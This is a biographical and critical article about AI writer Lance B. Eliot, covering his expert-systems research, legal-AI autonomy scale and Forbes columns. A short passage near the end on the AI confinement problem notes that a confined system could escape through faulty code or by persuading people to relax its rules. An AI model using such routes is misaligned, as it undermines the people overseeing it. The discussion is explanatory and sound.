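# Lance B. Eliot: career, books and writing on artificial intelligence

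## From university research to writing about self-driving cars, 1986 to 2019

Lance B. Eliot is an American consultant and writer on artificial intelligence (AI), best known for his long-running column on the Forbes website. Before the column, he had a university career that included, by his own account, a professorship at the University of Southern California (USC). He then spent years as a technology executive and ran his own consulting company, Techbrium. He writes prolifically for general readers, and the bookseller AbeBooks' page *Dr. Lance Eliot* lists 71 titles. His first firmly dated publication on AI appeared in June 1986, thirty-six years before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

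Most public information about the years in between comes from short author biographies that Eliot probably supplied himself. These agree on the outline of his career but rarely name an employer or a year. Most of the firm dates come from journal indexes, booksellers' data and a podcast feed.

### Expert systems and the 1986 article

Eliot's early work was on expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s. An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. Its builders usually interview the specialist and write the answers as if-then rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a case, chaining them together until it reaches a conclusion. When the expertise changes, the builders can edit the rules without changing the engine.

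Business was an obvious market. In *An Expert System for Cash Flow Analysis*, O'Leary described a program from Eliot's university that used such rules to find the source of a company's cash problems and recommend ways to ease them. Its knowledge came from ratio analysis (comparing figures in a firm's accounts) and from budgeted changes in cash flow. At Ohio State University, Allen (1986) applied the same technology to stock control in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence System for Inventory Management*, drawing on several experts instead of one. Allen reported that expert systems had already been used outside the research laboratory, with quite successful results.

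*Analogical Problem-Solving and Expert Systems* (Eliot, 1986), published the same year, covers a different way of reaching a conclusion, reasoning by analogy. The twelve-page article appeared in the second issue of *IEEE Expert*, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Its index terms include decision making and psychology as well as software terms, which fits the topic because people reason by analogy and psychologists were studying how they do it.

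An invented example shows the difference from rules. A garden shop runs short of cash every spring. A rule-based program might hold the rule "if stock has grown faster than sales, then cash is tied up in stock", find that the shop's accounts meet the condition, and advise smaller orders. That advice is reasonable given the rule, but a garden shop has to buy its plants before it can sell them. Unless someone has written a rule about seasonal trade, the program can't give better advice.

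A program that reasons by analogy starts with a store of old problems and their solutions. It might retrieve the case of a ski maker that bought its materials in summer and got paid in winter. It then matches the parts of the two problems, so that the ski maker's materials correspond to the shop's plants, and its winter sales to the shop's summer sales. Next, it applies the old solution to the new problem, which in this case means arranging a loan each year to cover the gap. Finally, it looks for differences that would make the old solution unsuitable. Perhaps the ski maker had firm orders to show the bank, while the shop has none and depends on good weather.

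Analogy spares the builders from stating every general rule in advance, but the program then needs a way to determine which similarities matter, which is hard. A second garden shop on the same street may have quite different finances from the first, while the ski maker, in another trade, has the same pattern of payments. A program that matches cases by surface features will retrieve the wrong precedent and apply it without signaling any doubt. Rules are easier to check because a person can read them and see why the program reached its answer. Lawyers who argue from precedent must also decide which similarities matter, though Eliot did not turn to AI and law in earnest until decades later.

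The index record lists Eliot's institution as the University of Southern California (USC), which places him there in 1986. It does not give his position. He also claims a USC doctorate, so he could have been either a faculty member or a doctoral student when he wrote the article.

### The professor and the executive

The biography accompanying Eliot's management book *On Being a Smart CIO* (2016) is the fullest account of the next three decades. According to the biography, Eliot holds a doctorate from USC, an MBA and a bachelor's degree in computer science. He was a professor at USC, where he founded and led a research laboratory on AI in business. He also held a faculty post at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and visiting professorships at universities the biography does not name.

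The biography does not date these posts, and it does not give the subject of the doctorate or the school that awarded the MBA. Eliot's seat on the board of the alumni association of USC's Marshall School of Business suggests a degree from that school, and a laboratory for AI in business would fit there, but both links are inferences. The evidence for UCLA is weaker than for USC, because the later biographies at AbeBooks, National Law Review and New Law Journal's *Dr Lance Eliot* all mention a professorship but not UCLA. They are much shorter, though, so Eliot may have left UCLA out only to save space.

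Eliot's business career is harder to trace because neither version of his biography names the companies involved. According to the 2016 version, he had spent over twenty years in industry, as a corporate officer, a chief information officer (CIO, the executive in charge of a company's computing) and a partner in "a major executive services firm". He had also founded, run and sold several technology businesses. The later version, at National Law Review, describes him as a former "top tech executive", a venture capitalist and a partner in a major consulting firm.

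The two partnerships may well be the same one, since "executive services" commonly means lending companies an experienced manager for a limited time, which could loosely be called consulting. Eliot certainly knew that business, and in January 2017 he wrote a guest post about interim CIOs for Heller Search, a recruiting firm that specialises in technology executives. He explained that a company that loses its CIO can take three to six months or longer to find a new one, and that a temporary CIO keeps the systems running in the meantime, restarts stalled projects and stops the best staff from leaving. Often both sides like the fit and make the arrangement permanent, he wrote, but some temporary CIOs prefer short assignments, some live too far away, and some are better at repairing a troubled department than running a calm one.

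The venture capital claim is more puzzling because it does not appear in the 2016 biography. That biography lists Eliot as a judge in USC start-up competitions and a mentor at incubators and accelerators, which help new companies get started. Either he became an investor after 2016 or the earlier text left out a credential that most people would include. No biography names a fund or an investment.

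Some of Eliot's smaller claims are easier to check because he names an organisation that could confirm them. He says he was elected to the international board of the Society for Information Management, an association of over 3,000 technology executives, and was vice chair of the Orange County chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery. He hosted a radio show, *Technotrends*, which American Airlines also carried on its in-flight audio. He lists work as senior science adviser to the vice chair of the congressional committee on science and technology, but does not name the vice chair.

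An earlier guest post, Heller Search's *CIO Selfie* (2014), gives a better sense of Eliot's executive years than any of the biographies. Writing as one CIO to others, Eliot reported what several chief executives had told him about their CIOs. One complained of a CIO who walked into a budget meeting without first settling matters with the finance director. Another was appalled by a CIO who had ordered the computer help desk to treat all callers alike, so that a salesperson about to close a large deal had no priority over a junior researcher who wanted more memory in a PC. Eliot judged that policy by the absurdity doctrine, the principle in American law that a strict reading must give way where it leads to nonsense.

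The posts make it likely that Eliot associated with CIOs, since a recruiter in that field has little reason to publish an outsider's advice on the job, but they do not establish where he was a CIO. The recruiter's author page, Heller Search's *About Lance Eliot*, names only one company, Techbrium.

### Techbrium, the column and the podcast

Techbrium Inc. appears in nearly every biography from 2018 onward, but several give Eliot different titles. He is its chief executive in a 2018 book, its "global CIO/CTO and Chief AI Scientist" at Heller Search, and its chief AI scientist at New Law Journal. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020), a paper from his later Stanford fellowship, also lists him as chief AI scientist but spells the company's name "Techbruim". His profile on Thinkers360, a directory of business speakers and advisers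 (*Lance Eliot*), lists him as founder and chief executive and marks the company's founding date and number of employees as undisclosed.

The only concrete description of Techbrium's work, at National Law Review, is that Eliot advises law firms about AI through the company. The biographies name no clients, products or colleagues. Eliot holds so many of the senior titles that Techbrium seems to be a small consultancy, perhaps existing mainly for Eliot's own advisory work.

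By 2017, Eliot was executive director of the Cybernetic Self-Driving Car Institute. Self-driving cars, his new subject, were attracting a great deal of money and press at the time. He wrote about them under the name "AI Insider" in a column for AI Trends, a trade news site.

In 2018 Eliot started a podcast, *Self-Driving Cars* (2018), which Apple's page lists as active from that year to 2026. Eliot (2018) released episodes quickly at first, with five between 17 and 29 July 2018 on egocentric design, programming interfaces, the theft of trade secrets, burnout among developers and "crossing the Rubicon". He nearly always took an idea from engineering, office life or history and considered what it means for driverless cars.

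Eight years later the format was the same, but episodes had slowed to one a month. From April to August 2026, Eliot (2026) covered zipper merging (two lanes of traffic taking turns to join), robots that could sit in the driver's seat of an ordinary car, stubbornness in self-driving cars, the blurring of recorded images to protect passers-by's privacy, and acceleration. Each episode note refers listeners to the Forbes column for more.

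Apple shows 100 episodes, which is probably too low. One episode a month since the summer of 2018 would add up to nearly that many, and Eliot released about two a week in the early months. The round figure looks like a limit on how many episodes the feed displays.

### The books

In September 2016 Eliot's biography listed four books he had written alone or with others, and more than 300 articles. AbeBooks now lists 71 titles, while a reader-review page for his *AI Guardian Angel Bots for Deep AI Trustworthiness* (2016) gives a total of 41. Neither count is reliable, because a bookseller's total can count different editions of the same book separately and the lower figure may be older. The listings suggest a total somewhere between 40 and 70, and on either count most of the books came after September 2016.

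The titles of Eliot's books show his change of subject. ThriftBooks' *Dr Lance Eliot* page lists fourteen books, eleven of them about self-driving cars. The other three are the guardian angel book, a guide to winning start-up pitch competitions and a book on how business leaders should change strategy. The car books have similar titles, such as *Crucial Advances for AI Driverless Cars*, *Leading Edge Trends for AI Driverless Cars* and *The Next Wave AI Self-Driving Cars*, and ten of the eleven have a subtitle about practical advances or practical innovations.

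Eliot's books on self-driving cars appeared in quick succession. *Advances in AI and Autonomous Vehicles* (Eliot, 2017), which has 252 pages, came out on 1 July 2017, and the 244-page *Innovation and Thought Leadership on Self-Driving Driverless Cars* (Eliot, 2017) followed on 24 July. Three more books appeared within eleven days at the end of the year. The first (Eliot, 2017) is dated 22 December and deals in part with cars at Level 5, the top of the standard scale of driving automation, where no human ever needs to take over. *Autonomous Vehicle Driverless Self-Driving Cars and Artificial Intelligence* (Eliot and Eliot, 2017), written with Michael Eliot, came out a week later. The third, a 346-page introduction (Eliot, 2018), is dated 1 January 2018.

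Eliot did not claim to have written the three books from scratch in eleven days. The introductory book is subtitled *The Best of the AI Insider*, and its description presents it as based on the column and on readers' responses. *State-of-the-Art AI Driverless Self-Driving Cars* (Eliot, 2018) also draws on the column, along with talks at industry events. He had worked this way before he wrote about cars, as *On Being a Smart CIO* collects pieces from his blog and radio show. The descriptions do not make clear how much he rewrote for the books, but counting each title as a separate piece of research would greatly overstate his output.

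All these car books appeared under the name LBE Press Publishing, which is almost certainly Eliot's own label. Its first three letters are his initials, and the Blackwell's listing for *Innovation and Thought Leadership* gives LBE Press as the imprint and Amazon's KDP Print, a service through which authors publish their own books, as the publisher. Self-publishing doesn't make a book's argument weaker, but it means the number of books is not evidence that outside editors or reviewers approved their contents. Two booksellers give the subtitle of the 2018 *State-of-the-Art* book as "Practical Adbances in Machine Learning and AI", a misspelling that a publishing house would normally catch.

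The most interesting idea in Eliot's early books appears in *AI Guardian Angel Bots for Deep AI Trustworthiness*, published in October 2016, before his run of books on self-driving cars. The book starts with a consumer who depends on an AI system and has no good way to judge it. Its main example is a passenger in a self-driving car. Eliot proposes giving the passenger a second AI, a "guardian angel bot", which watches the first one and may step in to guide it. The passenger would then have their own protection and would not have to rely only on the manufacturer's assurances.

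The idea is attractive because the guardian can have a simpler job than the system it watches. Noticing that a car is heading for a wall takes less skill than driving across a city. But the guardian needs access to the car's sensors, or sensors of its own, and to do more than give a warning, it needs access to the brakes. A manufacturer has good reasons to refuse that access to software it did not write. Someone must also decide which system takes priority when the two disagree. If the guardian mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes, it may cause a collision. And two systems trained on similar data can share a blind spot, in which case the second adds expense and reassurance but little safety.

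So the proposal works best where the guardian is truly independent and the safe response is obvious, such as slowing down on an empty road. It is weakest in heavy traffic, where a sudden stop is dangerous and a passenger would most want help. Eliot returned to the idea in March 2022, in a Forbes column on using ethical AI to monitor unethical AI. He again used self-driving cars as his example and warned that the arrangement "can be tricky".

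## A Stanford fellowship and a seven-level scale for AI in law

By the summer of 2020 Eliot had taken up law as a subject and was a fellow of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, where researchers look for ways to make the legal system more efficient and easier to use. Stanford's law school and engineering school run the center together. Harry Surden, a software engineer turned law professor, helped found it in 2006 and was its first research fellow, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Artificial intelligence and law* (2019).

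Stanford Law School's *CodeX Fellowship/FAQs* describes residential fellows, who work full time for pay, and non-residential fellows, who are unpaid. The advertisement for the year before Eliot's first papers, Stanford Law School's *CodeX Fellow (2019-2020 academic year)* (2018), offered residential fellows one to two years at the law school alongside computer scientists. Eliot's biographies do not specify which kind of fellowship he held. He kept his post at Techbrium and wrote a weekly newspaper column as well as his Forbes column, so the unpaid kind seems much more likely.

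The dates of the fellowship are approximate too. Eliot used the title in his papers of August 2020. Global Legal Post lists it beside his article from February 2022, and LawNext, a directory of legal technology, lists it beside an item from March 2023. The later biography at National Law Review, with a 2025 copyright line, says he "recently served as an invited Stanford Fellow". Websites are slow to update contributors' biographies, so he may have left well before 2025.

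### From driving levels to legal levels

The main result of the fellowship was a scale that Eliot (2020) set out in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, a 22-page paper dated 4 August 2020. "AI legal reasoning" is his term for computer systems that do the reasoning of lawyers, judges and juries. He wanted buyers and scholars to be able to use a single number to judge how advanced such a system was.

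He took the model from self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the J3016 scale, which runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can go anywhere a human driver could. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering and speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, it drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, it needs no human driver, provided it stays within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers built it for, such as one city or dry weather. In Robotics Law Journal's *LegalTech needs an AI measuring stick*, Eliot gave Tesla's Autopilot as an example of Level 2 and Waymo's driverless cars as an example of Level 4.

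For legal AI, the operational design domain is an area of law. A system might handle family law without help but be useless for patent law, just as a self-driving car might be able to drive in Phoenix but not in a snowstorm.

Eliot derives the seven levels from simpler scales. A two-level scale, autonomous or not, would put a word processor in the same class as a program that predicts judgments. Adding a semi-autonomous level between them helps, but the levels on either side are still too broad. Eliot therefore divides assistance into simple and advanced, and autonomy into one area of law and all of it. He adds a level zero for work done on paper and a top level for superhuman ability. The SAE scale has no equivalent of that top level because it stops at what a human driver can do.

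| Level | Name | What belongs there | Status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual work on paper, perhaps with a calculator or fax machine | In use |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Most legal computing |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in everyday language, machine learning that predicts case outcomes | Some use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning that do legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
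| 4 | Domain autonomous | Legal reasoning without human help in a limited area of law | Not reached |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | The same across all areas of law, at human ability | Not reached |
| 6 | Superhuman | Legal reasoning beyond human ability | Indeterminate |

The steps between levels are unequal. A software company can move a product from Level 1 to Level 2 with an upgrade, and Eliot expected many to do so. Going from Level 3 to Level 4 means removing the lawyer, a far bigger change. He saw no clear path from there to Level 5 and included Level 6 only as a placeholder, without claiming that anyone would ever build such a system.

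He also bars fractional levels such as 3.5. The rule makes sense for a scale meant to restrain advertising claims. Without it, a vendor would be tempted to call a good Level 3 product a 3.9, and buyers could no longer tell from the number whether a lawyer had to stand by.

Both features make one of Eliot's comparisons misleading. *Shedding Light on Artificial Intelligence in the Law* (Eliot, 2020), written for an Oxford law faculty blog, describes the levels as a kind of Richter scale. Eliot's numbers only rank systems, whereas seismologists measure an earthquake's size with an instrument, to a decimal place, and each whole step means ground motion ten times larger.

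A deeper problem is that Eliot defines the lower half of the scale, Levels 0 to 3, mostly by examples of technology. He asks whether the system works alone only from Level 4 upwards, whereas SAE sorts cars by who steers, who watches the road and who takes over. Machine learning appears at both Level 2 and Level 3, depending on whether it predicts a case or reasons about one, but he gives no rule for telling these apart. Knowledge-based systems, which include the expert systems of his 1986 article, are at Level 3, so a 1980s program of hand-written rules could outrank a modern search tool that understands ordinary English.

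### Testing a vendor's claim

Suppose a vendor advertises a contract-review tool as Level 4. The tool reads a supplier's draft, marks the clauses that depart from the customer's usual terms, explains the risk in each and proposes new wording. The customer's lawyer then accepts or rejects the changes.

To qualify, the tool must work entirely on its own within some limited area of law. Reviewing contracts is a task, not an area of law, so the buyer should first ask which contracts the tool reviews and under whose law. "Supply contracts governed by California law" would be a reasonable answer. The buyer should then ask what happens if no lawyer looks at the result. If the vendor tells customers in its terms to have a lawyer check everything, the tool does not work on its own and does not qualify.

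That leaves Level 2 or Level 3. Spotting an odd clause by comparing it with thousands of old contracts is advanced assistance. Explaining why an indemnity would leave the customer paying for the supplier's mistakes is closer to legal reasoning, so Level 3 seems fair.

American states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law. In a follow-up paper, *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law*, Eliot (2020) asked how those rules would apply to software at each level. He used nine marks of legal practice, including giving legal advice, owing the client a duty of care, keeping confidences and being open to malpractice claims. At Level 1, software has none of them. At Level 2, it "maybe" gives legal advice and may carry some liability. At Level 3, it does give advice, and liability is likely. At Level 4, it claims to practise law, and the duties of a lawyer probably follow.

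A vendor who sincerely claims Level 4 should therefore be willing to accept those duties in the sales contract. A vendor whose small print includes the disclaimer "this is not legal advice" is in effect claiming no more than Level 2. Checking a vendor's claims against its contract is the most practical use of the scale, because small print is easier to inspect than software.

The grid has a gap at Level 3. Eliot quotes the American Bar Association's presumption that anyone who advises others about their legal rights is practising law. Yet his Level 3 systems give advice with no duty of care, no confidentiality and no exposure to malpractice claims. This works when the client gets the advice through a lawyer, because the lawyer carries those duties. A tenant who asks a Level 3 chatbot directly has none of these protections.

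If the vendor removes both the disclaimer and the lawyer, the tool works alone, but the definitions set no error rate it must meet. A tool that misses one dangerous clause in five would be autonomous only in the sense that nobody checks its work. Eliot concedes in the main paper that he has no test for whether a system has reached a given level. He also raises the possibility of legal liability for vendors, since a disappointed customer could cite the advertised level in court. He worries about premature regulation, which could write an untested scale into law.

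Eliot soon proposed a test for AI in law. *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (Eliot, 2020) adapts the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 idea of having a person question a human and a machine without seeing either. In Eliot's version, the questioner asks a lawyer and a machine about law, and the machine passes if the questioner cannot tell which answers come from the lawyer. Eliot allows several questioners, and lets the lawyer use a computer but not the AI under test.

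The test measures how closely a machine resembles a human lawyer, but a client needs correct advice. A fluent machine that is wrong may be hard to tell from a fluent lawyer who is wrong. Eliot notes that a machine might even fake human weakness, for instance by giving only a few digits of a long calculation. A Level 6 system would have to do something similar to pass, since its superior answers would reveal that it was a machine. Checking the tool on old contracts whose faults later came out in court would be more useful.

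### The legal singularity

Eliot also applied the scale to the legal singularity, which the legal scholar Benjamin Alarie predicted in 2016. Alarie argued that growing stores of data and better machine learning would one day "make legal uncertainty obsolete". People might still dispute the facts of a case, but once they had settled those, the legal result would be immediately clear to everyone. Alarie took the name from the technological singularity, the idea that machines will build ever better machines until humans can no longer follow or control them. His version doesn't require this runaway improvement and could arrive gradually, beginning with a field such as tax.

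*Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) treats the levels as stages in the arrival of a legal singularity. Nothing notable happens below Level 3, where researchers try the idea out. At Level 4, the singularity could take hold in separate fields such as family law or real estate. At Level 5 it would cover all of law, and at Level 6 a superhuman system would run it. Eliot says he is not predicting any of this. He also lists twelve questions on which writers about the singularity differ, such as whether it comes slowly, whether lawyers keep their jobs and whether anyone could still understand the law afterwards. The list is useful because people often argue about the singularity while picturing different things.

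The timetable is less convincing, because autonomy and legal certainty are separate matters. Human judges reason about law without supervision and across many fields, which is roughly what Level 5 requires of a machine, yet they still disagree with one another. A machine could match them and leave the law just as uncertain. To end the uncertainty, courts or legislatures would also have to treat the machine's answer as final, and no level on the scale covers that decision.

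Eliot's doubts about the singularity are more convincing than his timetable for it. He points out that absolute certainty in law may be impossible, because a single open question would rule it out. He cites the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, who argued that law becomes less certain over time as rules gather exceptions. He also cites the German philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that law should aim for justice and fitness for purpose as well as certainty, which means a perfectly predictable system could still be unjust.

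Other critics object to the kind of law that would result. Eliot reports Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou's argument that law is a social institution, and that a machine producing judgments from fixed rules would leave out the society that gives those rules their meaning. He replies that critics tend to assume the machine learning of their own day, whereas Alarie allowed for better methods. His reply answers complaints about crude software, but not Deakin and Markou's further point that deciding a case is an exercise of power, because a more capable machine would still be exercising that power.

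At least ten follow-up papers with a common pattern appeared in 2020. *AI and Legal Argumentation*, *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* and *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* each repeat the seven levels before applying them to a new topic. Some of the papers are more interesting than others. *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* covers law that a computer tailors to the moment, such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one driver on one rainy afternoon. Here the levels raise a real question about how much of the lawmaking the machine does. *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* sets seven principles of justice against the seven levels, but its labels for the effects mostly rename the levels: "traditional" up to Level 2, "emerging" at Level 3, and Phases X, Y and Z above that.

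### Articles for lawyers, and the scale since 2020

Eliot was promoting the scale to practising lawyers at the same time. Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper, lists 71 of his columns. Seventy ran between July 2020 and November 2021, almost exactly one a week, and the last ran in December 2022. Many cover the same topics as his papers from the same period, including legal argumentation, judgment prediction, the Turing test and antitrust.

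Eliot wanted lawyers to stop saying "robo-lawyer". In the *Law Gazette*, the magazine of the Law Society in London, he complained in August 2020 that the word suggests a machine with human abilities, frightens lawyers and misleads the public. A vendor that adds everyday-language search to its evidence-sorting software might be tempted to use the word, but calling the product Level 2 would make clear that it only assists. Eliot was fond of quoting the management writer Peter Drucker's maxim that you cannot manage what you do not measure, but his scale has no method of measurement.

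The scale does not seem to have caught on with vendors. In April 2023 Daniel Lewis, chief executive of the contract-review company LegalOn, published his own levels of autonomy for legal AI. In *How Autonomous is Your Legal AI Assistant?*, Lewis (2023) wrote that he believed the framework was "the first of its kind". He may have meant only the first for contract review, his main subject. But Eliot had by then spent nearly three years publicising a broader version in legal newspapers and magazines, hoping to reach readers like Lewis.

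The idea of adapting the driving scale to other fields has been more successful. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted it to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They observed that the field still had no standard way to classify or measure autonomy, a complaint Eliot had made about legal technology five years earlier.

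More recent work shows a weakness in giving each system a single number. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. Their five levels depend on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives each system two ratings, one for what it can do and another for what its owner allows it to do.

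Eliot's scale combines a tool's ability with the freedom it is given, and in law these often differ. A firm may own a tool with Level 4 ability, able to review every supply contract unaided, but use it as an assistant because a partner must sign each contract for insurance reasons. A careless company may give a weak chatbot Level 4 freedom by letting it advise tenants unsupervised. A single number cannot properly describe either tool. Feng and colleagues also suggest certificates of autonomy. If an outside body issued them, vendors would at least not be rating their own products.

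*Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects all scales of this kind, arguing that regulators are wrong to treat autonomy as a matter of degree because doing so puts a chatbot that waits for instructions on the same scale as an agent that operates other software by itself. The paper criticizes the EU's AI Act and similar rules, not Eliot, and its objection applies only partly to him, since he treats the step to Level 4 as a change from assistant to adviser. But his scale was designed to measure reasoning, not action. A system that explains how to reply to a legal claim and one that files the reply could get the same rating, although a mistake by the second could lose the case before anyone noticed.

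Eliot's statuses date from 2020, and Level 3 has since moved out of the laboratory. Ordinary commercial language models can now apply a rule to the facts of a dispute and draft the argument, which fits his description of machine learning that does legal reasoning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, citing work from 2025, that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation, which suggests that no system has reached Level 5. This does not rule out Level 4, because a system could work alone in one area of law and still fall far short of full autonomy.

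Eliot never fixed the size of a legal domain, so whether any system has reached Level 4 depends on how narrow a domain can be. If appeals against parking fines in one city count, some system may well have reached it. If the domain has to be as broad as family law, the system must cope with contested facts, frightened clients and emergency hearings, and someone must answer for its mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes that last problem as unsolved, because existing technical protocols can show that an agent had authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for what it did. Eliot had left the same question open at Level 5, unsure whether the system, its developers or the people who deploy it should be accountable.

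## The Forbes column on AI ethics, law and general intelligence

Eliot publishes his best-known work as a Forbes contributor, an outside writer contracted to post articles on the magazine's website. His column probably began in 2019, since its earliest dated piece seems to be an article from that December on the levels of self-driving.

Forbes turned to outside contributors because staff journalists are few and expensive. It had almost 3,000 contributors in 2019, according to Joshua Benton of Nieman Journalism Lab, whose criticism of the system Roush (2022) reported in Talking Biz News. Benton called the contributors "barely vetted, unedited" and wrote that Forbes expected them to produce a lot of articles. Some received a few hundred dollars a month, and more if they beat their traffic targets, while others were unpaid. According to *Forbes will now pay all contributors*, chief content officer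 Randall Lane eventually announced that every individual contributor would have a paid contract.

Forbes contributors were paid, but they were not staff. Columbia Journalism Review concluded that they would never get the vetting, monitoring and advice that staff writers get, and one contributor complained that people did not know the difference. Eliot's place at Forbes therefore shows that the company thinks his column is worth a contract, but not that an editor has tested his arguments.

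Brooker (2025), in *Forbes cuts dozens of contributing writers*, reported that Forbes ended many contributors' contracts in December 2025 and told contributors it expected at least two articles a month. One writer who lost his contract said he had written ten a month for 17 months. Eliot kept his place, as his columns continued in January and February 2026.

### Output and readership

Eliot writes far more than Forbes requires. His Thinkers360 profile lists 25 columns between 24 March and 15 June 2022, a pace of about 105 a year. In *A Year’s Worth Of Analyses And Insights About The Latest In AI*, he counted nearly 100 articles in 2025 on AI and mental health alone. He also wrote enough about artificial general intelligence that year to fill a separate round-up, so his total output has probably risen since 2022.

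By March 2023, Eliot (2023) claimed in his LawNext biography that the column had more than 6.8 million views. A later biography at National Law Review, with a 2025 copyright line, puts the total above 8.1 million. Both figures are Eliot's own, and a view shows only that someone opened the page.

If Eliot wrote at his 2022 pace from December 2019 to March 2023, he produced about 340 columns, and 6.8 million views would mean an average of 20,000 each. That is a respectable audience for long articles on AI policy, though a few popular columns may account for much of it. The later figure of 8.1 million was probably already out of date when the biography appeared. Otherwise, views slowed from about two million a year to well under one million just as ChatGPT was making AI a subject of general interest.

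### AI ethics, with a self-driving car in every headline

All 25 headlines from the spring 2022 columns mention self-driving cars, and 24 contain the phrase "AI Ethics" (the other has "Ethical AI"). Eliot often writes about AI ethics as if it were a person who is flustered, alarmed, tempted or fretting.

Eliot usually starts with an idea others are already discussing, explains it, and then applies it to self-driving cars. On 24 March, for instance, he discussed the call to "democratize" AI, agreeing that the subject was important but warning that the difficulties lay in the details. Self-driving cars give general readers a concrete example and let him draw on his years of writing about the industry.

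It suits some topics better than others. The 8 April column was about proxy discrimination, in which a system treats groups unequally by relying on information that stands in for a characteristic such as race. A driverless taxi company might tell its cars to wait where fares are highest, and so leave poorer neighborhoods with few taxis. That is a fair example, but most proxy discrimination is harder to see than a shortage of taxis. A loan applicant, for example, may never learn that a postcode counted against them.

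The columns also mix Eliot's own opinions with other people's. He was describing a debate when he wrote that some people predict a generation of "AI natives", or that a theory about bias and hidden power was "bubbling up". He gave his own opinion when he called faith in infallible AI a "nonsense belief", and when he wrote that accidents of all kinds were coming and that people needed to prepare for them. A headline about a controversial proposal therefore doesn't mean Eliot supports it.

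#### False claims of ethical AI

In his column of 9 June, Eliot wrote that those who engage in "ethics-washing", advertising AI as ethical without doing the work to make it so, "need to be called out". The ethics blogger Steven Mintz later quoted Eliot's legal argument against the practice in *Is Your Organization Practicing Ethics Washing?*, posted on Ethics Sage in May 2024.

Eliot writes that a company may be liable for the false claim itself, and also if its AI violates other laws, such as those against discrimination. For example, if a firm advertises its hiring software as free of bias but has never compared the software's scores for men and women, a customer could sue over the advertisement. If the software does score women unfairly low, rejected applicants could also sue, even if they never saw the advertisement.

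The second ground matters because a company can easily avoid the first. A court can check a claim like "We tested the scores of men and women and found no difference", but almost nothing could prove "We take fairness seriously" false. A company that fears a lawsuit may therefore make vaguer promises instead of building better software. Mintz makes the related point that firms may exaggerate because there are no agreed measures to hold them to. Eliot had noticed this problem too, writing in a column of 12 May that AI auditing was at an early stage and often overlooked ethics, although he expected that to change.

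#### Ordering companies to destroy AI

On 9 May Eliot wrote about "AI disgorgement", in which a government orders a company to destroy an AI system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had used the remedy several times since 2019. In 2021, for example, it required the maker of the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition technology the company had developed from users' pictures. Before then the FTC had often made offenders delete the data but let them keep what they had built with it. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner at the time, called the new approach an "important course correction".

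The argument for it is that a company may no longer need the data once it has trained a model, so deleting only the data leaves the company with most of the profit from breaking the law.

Eliot asked whether destroying the model was the proper remedy and whether it was realistic, and he left both questions open in his summary. A company can delete its main copy of a model in seconds, but destroying the model completely is difficult because customers may have copies and engineers may have used its output to train a newer one. Removing only what the model learned from the unlawful data is even harder, because a model does not store what it learned from each piece of data separately.

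His headline also extends the remedy to "misbehaving self-driving cars", but the FTC cases were about how companies had obtained their data, not how well the software worked. If a fleet of driverless cars kept failing to stop for school buses, regulators would want the maker to take the cars off the road, find the fault and fix it. Destroying the software could also destroy the evidence. Disgorgement makes more sense for a car company whose software drives well but was trained on stolen recordings.

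#### Using AI against AI

Eliot built on his guardian angel idea in two more columns besides the March one on ethical AI as a monitor. On 16 May he considered using adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail, against harmful AI. Criminals might put stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but a protester could use a similar trick to confuse a facial recognition camera. Eliot thought such attacks might be useful but admitted that they raised difficult ethical questions.

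In his column of 15 June, Eliot went further and discussed training AI to be toxic on purpose. He called this a controversial position and summed it up with the saying "it takes one to know one". The reasoning is that a filter for abusive messages learns from examples, and a toxic AI can produce as many examples as its builders want. But the filter then learns to catch the machine's insults, and real bullies may use different ones. Anyone who steals the toxic AI also gets a tool for harassment. Eliot had covered that kind of risk two weeks earlier, in a column on "dual-use" AI that people can turn to what he called Doctor Evil projects.

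#### Keeping AI confined

On 5 May Eliot wrote about the confinement problem, which is how to stop an AI system from affecting the world in ways its owners have not allowed. He called it vexing and a tough challenge. Engineers can run a system on a computer with no internet connection, but they have to read its answers for it to be of any use. Those answers can include faulty code that someone later installs, or arguments that persuade someone to relax the rules. Each extra connection makes the system more useful but also gives it another way to affect the world outside.

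The car is a good example because nobody can seal one off. It has to sense the street, receive updates and move among people, and it weighs a ton or more. Its makers can only restrict what it does, for instance by having separate, simpler software cap its speed. That software has the same drawbacks as a guardian angel bot.

### Generative AI and mental health

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Eliot's main subject moved from cars to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. By 2025 he was writing about its use in mental health nearly twice a week.

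One of these columns dealt with AI personas, which a user creates by prompting a chatbot to act as a particular kind of person throughout a conversation. According to DB Recovery Resources' *Simulated therapists and patients*, Eliot examined personas of therapists and patients, which people increasingly use for training and research.

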